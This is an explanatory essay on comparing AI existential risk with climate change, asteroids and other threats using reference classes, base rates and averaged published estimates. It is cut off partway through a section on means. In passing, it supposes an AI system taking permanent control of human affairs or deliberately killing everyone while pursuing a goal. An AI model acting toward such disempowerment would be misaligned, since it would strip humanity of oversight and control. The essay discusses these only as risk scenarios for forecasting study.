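# Comparing AI Risk with Other Existential Risks by Means of Reference Classes

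## Existential risks, reference classes and the question being asked

An existential risk is a threat that could kill everyone or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Published lists of such threats include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, and people often use these lists to judge how seriously to take AI. A common claim is that AI is about a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. This figure follows from two estimates by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance over the next century at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Ord meant both as personal estimates, accurate to within roughly a factor of ten. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he later reviewed how these risks had changed.

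Doctors can say that heavy smokers are many times more likely than non-smokers to die of lung cancer because researchers have counted the deaths. Comparisons of existential risks have no such count behind them. The ratio between two risk estimates can still be meaningful, but only if both describe the same outcome over the same period and whoever produced them had a defensible way of getting from evidence to a number.

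### Existential catastrophe, extinction and global catastrophe

In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord credits the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by his colleague Nick Bostrom and explains it as the risk that everyone dies, or that civilisation collapses and never recovers. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) adopts Bostrom's later, broader definition as a starting point. That definition includes any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, so it covers a case that matters a good deal for AI, in which people survive but never again decide their own future.

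An existential catastrophe is human extinction, meaning the death of all humans, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, such as unrecoverable collapse or lasting disempowerment. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, though not necessarily everyone, and writers set different thresholds for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, that sets it at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets only the lower threshold.

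A nuclear war between Russia and the United States shows how a global catastrophe can differ from extinction and from an existential catastrophe. One modelling team cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that more than 5 billion people could die, most of them from famine after smoke dimmed the sun. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. On the first estimate, the war would be a global catastrophe by any threshold in use, but ÓhÉigeartaigh judges it unlikely to cause extinction directly, since billions would remain alive. Whether it would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors manage to do over the following centuries. If an AI system took permanent control of human affairs but left everybody alive, that would be an existential catastrophe but, with no deaths, neither extinction nor a global catastrophe.

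Even careful writers use these terms interchangeably. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article examining Ord's numbers, the data scientist Steven Stern describes the entries in Ord's table as chances of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh does the same with the AI figure, after stating that his review would use the two terms interchangeably. The substitution does little harm for asteroids, which cannot take power from humans, but it may do a lot for AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a self-described rough survey of base rates for AI risk, Freitas-Groff points out that extinction leaves out permanent disempowerment. Ord's 1 in 10 figure does not show how much of the risk is extinction and how much is something else.

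Ord's "1 in 1,000" for climate change is his estimate of the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, though people take it as a measure of how bad climate change is likely to be. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) notes that Ord does not rule out disasters that kill billions, and these are probably far more likely than the existential catastrophes his numbers describe. The hundredfold ratio between his AI and climate figures therefore doesn't show which is more likely to kill a billion people this century.

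### Base rates, the outside view and the inside view

After fixing the outcome to forecast, a forecaster still needs a starting probability. This can come from a reference class, a set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar to the one at hand. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay sceptical of forecasts of AI existential risk, introduces the idea with car insurance. No insurer knows whether a particular driver will crash next year, but insurers do know how often similar drivers crashed in the past. The class might be all drivers in the same city, and an insurer who knows the driver's age or type of car can narrow it. The base rate is the share of cases in the class in which the outcome occurred. If 6 in 100 such drivers crashed last year, the base rate is 6%.

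The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to the same idea through a failure of his own, which he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. Fox's own estimate had been much like everyone else's, but he now realised that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had needed between seven and ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and the textbook was never used in a classroom.

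The two-year forecast came from what Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view. The members extrapolated from their own plan, the chapters already written and the pace so far. They could not foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would delay them, because each was improbable on its own. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores the plan and looks at what happened to similar projects. Other teams had unforeseeable troubles too, so their records already include the resulting delays.

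Forecasters who take the outside view can still use the details of a case. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor for later adjustment. If someone has to guess a woman's height and knows only that she lives in New York, they should guess the average for women in the city. If they then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, they should guess higher. Similarly, Fox's remark that the team was a little below average called for raising the forecast chance of failure slightly above 40%.

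Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made the general claim in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat a decision they face as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Freitas-Groff quotes their statement that, where forecasters use both methods equally well, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Philip Tetlock has studied forecasters for decades. According to Freitas-Groff's summary of *Superforecasting*, which Tetlock wrote with Dan Gardner, the best forecasters typically use both methods, starting from a base rate and then adjusting it for the particulars of the case.

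How much of this carries over to existential risk? The textbook story is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and rests his argument on general grounds, provided the forecaster has chosen the class properly. Large construction projects make a better test. In *The outside view*, Collins describes a database of major projects built up by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, in which forecasters typically overestimated demand for new railways by 51%. Planners have used the database to correct estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. It works because the projects in it are finished, they resemble one another, and their outcomes were recorded.

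Kahneman and Lovallo found that the inside view makes people too optimistic about their own plans. A detailed story in which AI destroys humanity is an inside view, and so is a laboratory's detailed plan for preventing it. The research on projects gives some reason to distrust the plan, but it does not show whether people who reason from such stories overestimate or underestimate the probability of disaster.

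### The reference class problem

Kahneman's proviso about choosing the class properly raises an old difficulty. The English logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any single thing has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the outcome of interest may have a different frequency in each. Suppose the insured driver is 23 and drives a small family car. In her city last year, 9% of drivers under 25 crashed, and 3% of drivers of small family cars did. The insurer can use records for young drivers of small family cars if it has them. Otherwise it has two correct frequencies for the same woman, and it can't determine which to prefer by counting more drivers in either class.

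The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its modern form, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but it does not help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with young drivers and drivers of small cars. Narrower classes also have less data. If the driver is described in enough detail, she is the only member of her class, and there is no data yet on her next year.

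Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the reference class problem arise for the other main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief, as well as for the view that defines probability as frequency. He added that the accounts that avoid the problem do so by giving no guidance about what to believe. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief does not settle which facts about the world ought to constrain that belief.

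Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem. The choice of data might shift a driver's estimated risk by perhaps 20%, but they insure many drivers, so the errors can even out. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues more formally that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the problem, though these tools cannot solve it for an individual case. Political forecasters are in a harder position. Tetlock's example is Greece's possible exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015 because no country had ever left. One could still count it among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. An existential catastrophe from AI is also a single case, and it resembles recorded cases so much less than a Greek exit did that some critics deny it has a usable reference class at all.

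### A source of priors and a scale

One reference class that people propose for AI is the list of alleged threats to humanity. Each entry is a candidate risk, meaning anything that someone has seriously proposed as a possible cause of existential catastrophe, whether or not the proposal is right. People use such a list in two different ways, and often switch between them without noticing.

The list, used as a reference class, gives a prior for AI, which is the probability to hold before considering the specific evidence about AI. The forecaster pretends to know only that AI is a candidate risk, much as Kahneman's guesser knew only that the woman lived in New York, and asks how dangerous candidate risks generally turn out to be. The forecaster then considers the specific arguments about AI and updates the prior to a posterior, the probability given that evidence. Freitas-Groff defends this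 procedure by arguing that the case for danger from AI rests largely on intuitive argument, so other things people have argued could cause extinction are a natural benchmark. In most sciences, evidence soon outweighs a poor prior, but Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) observe in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that evidence about existential risk is so sparse that priors matter disproportionately.

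The list can be used as a scale to show where a given estimate for AI falls among the other risks, as in the comparison with climate change. Stern distinguishes calibration, the correctness of the probabilities themselves, from discrimination, the ability to put risks in the right order. Stern sees no basis for crediting Ord's numbers with calibration. A forecaster may discriminate well even when every number is off, but saying that one risk is "a hundred times likelier" than another requires more than the right order. If the true chances were 1 in 1,000 for AI and 1 in 10,000 for climate change, Ord would have ranked the two correctly and overstated the ratio tenfold. Stern also disputes the ranking and would place AI much lower than Ord does.

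The same estimate can make AI risk look smaller or larger, depending on whether it is used in a reference class or on a scale. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million. Including that figure in a reference class lowers the prior for AI, because it is evidence that candidate risks are mostly harmless. On a scale, it makes the risk from AI look enormous by comparison. Someone who cites asteroids first to make AI seem alarming and later to show that alarming things rarely happen has changed the question. Unlike a scale, a reference class used to set a prior for AI must also exclude the existing estimate for AI, because including it would make the calculation circular.

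The list is also an unusual reference class because it contains no catastrophes. Some of Fox's teams had failed and some of the insurer's drivers had crashed, but none of the candidate risks has ended humanity. Anyone able to draw up the list would count zero, however dangerous the past had been, because extinction would have left no one to do the counting. Most of the cases are also unfinished. A nuclear arsenal that has not yet destroyed civilisation still could, so it is more like a driver still on the road than one who got through the year.

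The count provides so little information that people who build a prior from the list commonly use the probability someone has assigned to each entry, which makes the base rate an average of estimates. A few of these estimates are based on physical evidence. For asteroids, researchers can count craters on the moon or extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones. Even so, the asteroid estimates differ widely. Stern compares Ord's 1 in a million with a calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti that puts the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million.

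The spread can be much wider elsewhere. Beard and his co-authors report that two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a global pandemic differed by a factor of more than ten million. Both multiplied the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that containment would then fail. An average that includes this risk will depend heavily on which of the two estimates the compiler uses.

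## Compiling a list of candidate risks

Anyone who wants to derive a prior for AI from other candidate risks, or to rank AI among them, must first decide which risks to count. Published lists differ partly because their compilers had different purposes. In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom mapped the ways humanity could lose its future and sorted them into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A bang is a sudden disaster that ends intelligent life, and his examples include nuclear war, asteroid impacts and a badly programmed superintelligence. In the other three groups, intelligent life continues, at least for a time, but never achieves most of what it could have. Because Bostrom was mapping possibilities, he included far-fetched ones, such as the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living.

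Pamlin and Armstrong wrote *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) to prompt governments and companies to act. Beard and colleagues gathered published estimates to examine the methods behind them. In 2020 Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, combined their collection with other estimates in a public spreadsheet that anyone can add to. ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote his 2025 review to establish what could kill everyone and how likely it is. None of these compilers was building a reference class for AI, so a forecaster who borrows one of their lists also adopts choices made for another purpose.

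### Which risks to include

Pamlin and Armstrong found that most organisations working on global threats do not explain how they chose those threats. For their own selection, they searched 178 books and reports and identified 40 surveys that each covered at least three threats. They had access to 22 of these, and added ten reports from the World Economic Forum, which they counted as one source. They then drew up a list of 34 threats and checked it against the priorities of 19 organisations. A risk stayed on the list only if some publication indicated that it could end civilisation or humanity, and if people could influence its probability or effects. Finally, they held two workshops, where experts removed nothing and added one entry, the collapse of the global economic or social system.

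Climate change came up in 21 of the surveys, nuclear war in 18, accidents in high-energy physics in 13, and AI in 11. The final list includes AI but not physics accidents, so frequency of mention did not decide which risks were included.

Including only risks that people can do something about is a poor way to build a reference class, though it suits a call to action. Pamlin and Armstrong left out nearby gamma-ray bursts because nothing useful can be done about them. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, stellar explosions close enough to threaten life on Earth happen only once every 250 to 500 million years. If a forecaster leaves out a risk this unlikely, the prior for AI derived from the remaining cases will be a little too high.

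A list of present dangers also omits risks that investigation has since ruled out. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller's calculations suggested that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end human life. Robert Oppenheimer had the calculations checked, and the resulting report, LA-602, concluded that Teller was wrong, though it called for further work. Atmospheric ignition belongs in the reference class because a leading physicist seriously proposed it, on the evidence he had, and it turned out to be harmless. If the compiler includes only risks that still look dangerous, the class will make candidate risks in general look more dangerous than they are. The compiler should therefore select risks by who proposed them and what evidence they had at the time, regardless of how the proposals turned out.

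AI belongs in the class only if it passes the same test as the other risks. If the person compiling the list admits only risks whose probability someone has estimated from physical data, asteroids and supervolcanoes qualify but AI does not, since every source on AI in the collection of Beard and colleagues relied at least partly on opinion. A prior from that class would not apply to AI. At the other extreme, a rule that admits anything a few people have feared will let in hundreds of weak proposals, and AI would be unusual among them because many leading researchers take it seriously.

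### How to divide them

Once the compiler has a rule for inclusion, they must still decide what counts as one risk. "Biotechnology" can be one entry or several. ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses natural pandemics, biological weapons and mirror bacteria under one heading. (Mirror bacteria are hypothetical synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because they might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.) Pamlin and Armstrong gave pandemics and synthetic biology an entry each. Five years later the Global Challenges Foundation, which had published their work, brought out *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020), whose contents list eight risks instead of twelve. The new list dropped nanotechnology, bad global governance, system collapse and unknown consequences,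 and replaced synthetic biology with biological and chemical warfare. A forecaster who uses a simple count can therefore get a different prior for AI from each list, which is an odd result.

The choice of unit also affects how risks rank. An entry for "AI" usually covers every way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas mirror bacteria are only one scenario within biotechnology. To make the entries comparable, either AI should be broken down into scenarios as well, or the other entry should be biotechnology as a whole.

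Some catastrophes fit under two headings however carefully the compiler defines them. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe: people could use it to fight more destructive wars, it could speed up sciences such as biology faster than people learn to govern them, or people could lose control of a system far more capable than themselves. An engineered pandemic whose makers used AI to design the pathogen fits both the second route and biotechnology, so counting it under both headings inflates the total.

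One solution is to list each catastrophe under its direct cause, which for an AI-assisted pandemic is the pathogen, and to treat AI as a risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of existential catastrophe from other causes. Another is to list under AI every catastrophe that would not have happened without it. Both are defensible as long as the compiler treats climate change the same way. Climate change could contribute to a nuclear war, for example. If the compiler lists AI-assisted pandemics under AI but wars brought on by warming under "nuclear", the list will exaggerate how much riskier AI is than climate change.

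Overlaps can also work in the other direction. Pamlin and Armstrong point out that a sufficiently powerful AI could help to combat most of the other risks on their list, so the probability of an asteroid disaster depends slightly on what happens with AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge now maintains a database that grew out of the collection by Beard and his co-authors. CSER recommends against combining estimates without first reviewing all the ways they might interact. The database also includes conditional estimates, such as the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential if it happened. Averaging that estimate with the unconditional chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war would be a mistake, because the conditional estimate leaves out how unlikely the war itself may be.

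### Outcome and time horizon

Pamlin and Armstrong call an impact "infinite" if civilisation collapses into a state of great suffering and never recovers, or if all human life ends. They thought none of their twelve risks was likely to cause this directly, so they also defined a lower level, the infinite impact threshold, at which damage could set off a chain of events leading to collapse and eventually to an infinite impact. Experts suggested two billion deaths within a fairly short time as a provisional threshold. Where they could, Pamlin and Armstrong gave each risk two probabilities, one for reaching the threshold and one for an infinite impact. A reader who mistakes the first for the second will overestimate the chance of an infinite impact. They acknowledge that their definition is narrower than existential catastrophe. It seems to exclude a future in which people live comfortably but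 have permanently lost power to AI systems.

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), raised this dependence on severity first in his reply to Beard and his co-authors. His summary, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, explains that the probability of an existential catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds a minimum severity, and that researchers set this minimum differently. Beard and his co-authors had set it at the collapse of civilisation, while other studies set it at extinction. One supervolcano can therefore have two correct probabilities, and a list that mixes them may rank it above or below AI only because of the minimum chosen. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox added the difficulty that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can be used with or without an implied value judgement.

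The periods that the estimates cover need the same attention. The estimates that Pamlin and Armstrong assembled cover 100 years, except the one for extreme climate change, which covers 200. Comparing it directly with the AI estimate therefore counts an extra century of climate risk. Halving the climate estimate would not necessarily fix this, because warming accumulates and more than half of the risk may lie in the second hundred years.

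Converting an annual figure to a century can also introduce errors. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, quote an estimate that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies, with 90% confidence, between 0.001% and 7%. They warn that policymakers and the media tend to turn such ranges into single numbers. A compiler who does the same might use the midpoint, about 3.5%, or the geometric mean, about 0.08%. If the chance were the same every year, the midpoint would imply a 97% chance of war within a century, and the geometric mean about 8%. Both figures are for war, which might not cause an existential catastrophe. For AI, a constant yearly chance is hard to defend, since the danger depends on when systems of a certain capability arrive.

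### Where the numbers come from

Some entries, such as those for asteroids and supervolcanoes, are based on the physical record, but these estimates can still be imprecise. One study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that eruptions as large as Toba, about 74,000 years ago, occur once every 60,000 to 6 million years.

Researchers may extrapolate from smaller events when nobody has recorded one of the relevant size. For example, they may assume that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but not vanishingly so, and use it to estimate the chance of an attack far worse than any so far. The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher who said that two such calculations for extreme solar storms left the probability "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

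Other numbers come from surveys of experts or from one author's judgement. In the review by Beard and colleagues, which covered 66 sources and 13 kinds of hazard, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to specific data, models or analytical arguments. A compiler has to mix opinions with measurements, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, whereas asteroid impacts leave craters, which are better evidence than a poll. AI's place on the list therefore partly reflects how willing people are to give high estimates. The asteroid figure depends less on this, although someone still has to judge whether an impact would kill everyone.

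Researchers could try to improve the weaker entries by using better methods, but Baum noticed that, of the ten methods Beard and his co-authors had rated, those with the best results were generally the hardest to use. Adapting a large scientific model, for example, scored well on everything except accessibility. Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off but replied that the field could easily improve on both counts. In their original article, they had complained that researchers often failed to state their uncertainty or explain their reasoning, even when this would have taken little extra effort. GCRI also reports Baum's view that a probability matters only if it affects a decision. A measure that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the probability. That is a fair point about policy, but it does not help someone who has to choose between spending on AI and spending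 on asteroids.

An estimate may also have been made for a purpose other than forecasting. Rowe and Beard distinguish numbers meant to predict an event from rougher ones meant to rank priorities, and from placeholders that let different groups proceed with their work. The economist Nicholas Stern needed a probability of human extinction for his 2006 review of climate economics, because the chance that future people will not exist affects how much weight to give their welfare. The literature review by Beard and colleagues later included his number among its estimates of extinction risk. A forecaster can reasonably collect it too, but should know that Stern wanted it for a discount rate and may have needed less accuracy than someone comparing extinction risks.

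### Repeated estimates

A long list of sources can rest on very few original judgements. An informal survey of researchers that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom carried out in 2008 accounts for five of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, because it supplied figures for several risks. Later authors quoted it repeatedly. Aird started his spreadsheet partly because he thought the survey had influenced far too many people, himself included, and he expected Ord's figures to do the same.

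The extreme case is a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani. Several authors cite it for an estimate of existential risk based on the apparent absence of other intelligent life. When Beard and colleagues looked for the paper, they found that Pisani had never published it and that it was not available online. A reader who saw the estimate in three places might reasonably have assumed that three people had checked it. Beard and colleagues also note that existential risk researchers widely cite one estimate for supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider pessimistic.

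Agreement between estimates can also mislead when none was copied from another. Ord put the total chance of existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, or 17%, and the 2008 survey gave 19% for extinction by 2100. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes the similarity and stresses that both are subjective. Both also came from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom were colleagues. Pamlin and Armstrong drew on much the same circle. Armstrong worked at the institute, Bostrom helped to start the project, Baum led the literature review, and the acknowledgements include Ord, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh. People who have discussed a question together for years may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

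In the slides for his talk *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, Aird acknowledges that collections like his own miss many estimates, go out of date, and give weak sources the same weight as good ones. People who combine the entries often mix different periods and outcomes, for example by treating the detonation of one nuclear weapon by a state as comparable to a nuclear war that kills a million people. He adds that a database may overstate agreement, because some of its entries are not independent, and that it may anchor readers on numbers that were little better than noise. His spreadsheet has columns for the period, exactly what each person was estimating, and a subjective quality weighting, and these are more useful to a forecaster than the headline percentages.

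### How far one entry can vary

Asteroids are among the best understood candidate risks, so they are a good test of how much the choice of source affects an estimate. The table below lists figures that appear in discussions of extinction or existential risk from impacts, with yearly rates converted to rates per century.

| Source | What the figure describes | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman, cited by Rowe and Beard | Extinction-level impact | 1 in 100,000 |
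| Ord, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh | Impact by an asteroid over 1 km wide | 1 in 120,000 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Impact by an object at least 5 km wide | 1 in 200,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from an impact | 1 in 1 million |
| A critic of Ord on an online forum | Human extinction from an asteroid or comet | 1 in 450 billion |

The third figure is a long-run average of one such impact every 20 million years. Ord's figure for asteroids over 1 km is lower than one might expect by comparison, since smaller asteroids hit more often. He was forecasting the coming century rather than a typical one, and his figure takes account of what astronomers found when they worked out the paths of about 95% of asteroids over 1 km.

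The critic's figure is about 450,000 times lower than Ord's, and very little of this gap need come from astronomy. Suppose both accept that an asteroid over 1 km wide has a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting the Earth, and that such asteroids account for nearly all of the danger. Ord's estimate then implies roughly a 1 in 8 chance that the impact would be an existential catastrophe, while the critic's implies about a 1 in 4 million chance that it would kill everyone. Part of the difference arises because Ord also counts a collapse from which the survivors never recover. The rest is a disagreement about whether some people would find food during the dark years after an impact, which counting more craters would not settle. The same critic puts extinction from nuclear war at about 1 in 1.7 billion per century.

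The critic also argues that even extinction might not be an existential catastrophe, because another intelligent species could evolve and take humanity's place. The critic considers a repeat of the disaster that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and assumes that such disasters happen every 66 million years on average and that, after human extinction, a new intelligent species has an even chance of appearing before the next one. The average wait for a successor is then 132 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If waiting times are exponentially distributed, the chance that no successor appears in time is e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. This would lower the critic's figure for existential risk from asteroids by another factor of about 2,000.

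The even chance is the weak step because it comes from a single case, the appearance of humans after the last such disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh counts five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years, and as far as anyone knows only the most recent was followed by a species that could build a civilisation. If the true chance per interval is much lower than a half, most of the reduction disappears. A compiler may also define the permanent loss of humanity as an existential catastrophe regardless of what evolves afterwards. If a compiler averages this critic's figures with Ord's as though they measured the same thing, the result will hide a dispute about human survival and perhaps another about what is at stake.

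### Risks that nobody has named

Anyone compiling a list of risks has to deal with dangers they have not thought of. Pamlin and Armstrong gave these an entry, "unknown consequences", for risks that each look extremely unlikely but may be significant together. Only one of the surveys they examined mentioned unknown risks, and none of the 19 organisations did. But ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that the greatest direct risk of human extinction comes from technologies nobody has developed yet.

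People tend to underestimate how much belongs in a leftover category, even when they know the subject well. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. They asked people what share of cases in which a car fails to start was due to each cause on the diagram. The full version listed the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine faults, vandalism and "all other problems". A shorter version left out several of these causes, which then belonged under "all other problems". Experienced mechanics who saw the full version attributed 44% of failures to the omitted causes and "all other problems" combined. Mechanics who saw the short version should therefore have put about 44% under "all other problems", but they put only 22% there and attributed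 the rest to the causes still listed. Laypeople made the same error.

It is uncertain how strongly this affects estimates of existential risk. In the car example, the car had already failed to start, so the shares given to the possible causes had to add up to 100%, and paying more attention to one cause lowered the share given to others. The chances of different existential catastrophes have no such fixed total, so a respondent who forgets about unknown technologies could underestimate the overall risk without changing the figure for AI. But naming causes can also raise the total, because several specific disasters are easier to imagine than "something else". Beard and colleagues report that Sandberg and Bostrom listed this among the biases that might have affected their 2008 survey.

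AI can be the largest named risk in a ranking and still be smaller than all the unnamed risks combined. A forecaster who wants AI's share of the total should ask people for the total before showing them the list. The category of unnamed risks does not belong in a reference class, because nobody has proposed a specific danger in it that could turn out to be real or imaginary.

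## Turning a list into a starting probability

Freitas-Groff derived a prior for AI from other threats in two ways. He averaged published estimates of how likely known threats are to cause human extinction. He also counted past inventions that people might reasonably have feared would end humanity, none of which did. Over fifty years, the prior for extinction alone is 0.0054% (about 1 in 19,000) using the average and 3.9% (about 1 in 25) using the count.

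### Averaging the known extinction risks

Freitas-Groff would bet that many educated readers who first encountered the arguments about asteroids or supervolcanoes without knowing what respectable people think of them would find them about as convincing as the arguments about AI. He adds that extinction is a very demanding outcome, since almost everyone has to die at around the same time. If that is hard to bring about by any route, estimates for other threats give a rough starting probability for AI before anyone looks at AI itself.

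He admitted only estimates with some empirical basis. This ruled out Ord's personal estimates for man-made risks and the "unknown consequences" entry from Pamlin and Armstrong, which relied on an expert survey. That left 16 yearly estimates. Seven come from Pamlin and Armstrong and seven from *The Precipice*. He adapted the other two, for bioterrorism and biological warfare, from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). The table gives the nine largest. For chances this small, the fifty-year figure is almost exactly fifty times the yearly figure.

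| Entry | Chance per year, in millionths | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | 11.2 | 0.056% |
| Biological warfare | 2.6 | 0.013% |
| Synthetic biology | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| Nanotechnology | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| Asteroid over 10 km wide, average century | 0.67 | 0.0033% |
| Climate change | 0.5 | 0.0025% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5 | 0.0025% |
| Gamma-ray burst | 0.4 | 0.002% |
| Supernova, average century | 0.2 | 0.001% |
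| The other seven entries combined | 0.05 | 0.0003% |

The 16 estimates cover only about 13 separate threats, because asteroids appear three times and supernovae twice. Freitas-Groff therefore started from equal weights, reduced them for entries that largely repeated one another, and occasionally made exceptions where he thought the intuitive case was strong enough. The weighted arithmetic mean over fifty years is 0.0054%, the weighted geometric mean is 0.00037%, and the largest single entry is 0.056%. The weights make little difference to the arithmetic mean, which would be 0.0057% with equal weights.

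Several entries give the chance of something milder than extinction. The asteroid figures from *The Precipice* give the chance that an asteroid more than 10 km wide hits the Earth, and Freitas-Groff in effect treats every such impact as the end of humanity. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, assumed only that such an impact had at least a 1% chance of causing extinction, and noted that there is no scientific consensus on this. The supernova and gamma-ray-burst entries give the chance of an explosion that destroys more than 30% of the ozone layer, which people might also survive. The entries from Pamlin and Armstrong include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The average is therefore too high as an estimate of the chance of extinction.

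Freitas-Groff nevertheless expects the average to be too low for AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident and an AI system pursuing a goal could do it on purpose. But he says it might instead be too high, because he included only threats that researchers had studied well enough to quantify, and the danger from AI is less well demonstrated than those.

### The bioterrorism estimate

The largest entry, 0.056%, is the yearly bioterrorism figure of 1.12 in 100,000 multiplied by fifty. With equal weights, it makes up 62% of the sum used to calculate the arithmetic mean. The mean of the other 15 entries is 0.0023%, less than half the mean of all 16. The prior for AI therefore depends heavily on one estimate of the chance that terrorists would kill everyone with a disease.

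Nobody has carried out an attack remotely like that, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from small ones. Earlier research had found that deaths from terrorism follow a power law. For attacks with biological and chemical weapons, the chance that an attack kills more than x people was roughly x^(−0.5), so a death toll a hundred times larger is a tenth as likely. For 5 billion deaths, the formula gives (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000 attacks. They assumed that there would be one attack a year and that 10% of attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, which gave a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

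Freitas-Groff dropped the 10% adjustment, which he regarded as based on intuition, and raised the death toll to 8 billion. The formula then gives 1.12 in 100,000. The two changes are consistent, since an attack that kills 8 billion people would leave hardly anyone to recover, but the new figure is eight times the original.

An extrapolation this long is very sensitive to the exponent. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the chance of 8 billion deaths would be about ten times lower, and if it were 0.4, about ten times higher. We can hardly tell from the record of small attacks which exponent is right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their rate of one attack a year from a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. Only one of them killed anybody (the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people). But their formula assumes that every attack kills at least one person. If only 1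 attack in 42 does so, the estimate is about forty times too high.

It may also be too low. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that historical data cannot reflect what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons much easier to build. They warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and offer them only for rough comparisons. The estimates were enough to show that reducing extinction risk can be good value for money even if the risk is tiny, but they are a weak basis for more than half of a prior for AI.

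The starting probability also depends on which estimates are admitted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote the 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 at 2%, or about 1.1% over fifty years if the risk is constant. Freitas-Groff excludes survey opinions, but adding this one as a seventeenth entry with equal weight would have raised the arithmetic mean about twelvefold, to 0.07%.

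### Arithmetic and geometric means

The two means that Freitas-Groff reports differ by a factor of about 15. An example with three probabilities, 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%, shows why. Their arithmetic mean is 3.4%, almost all of it due to the 10%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the forecaster converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), which gives about 1 to 100,000, 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 9. The forecaster then multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability, which is 0.10%, close to the middle number.

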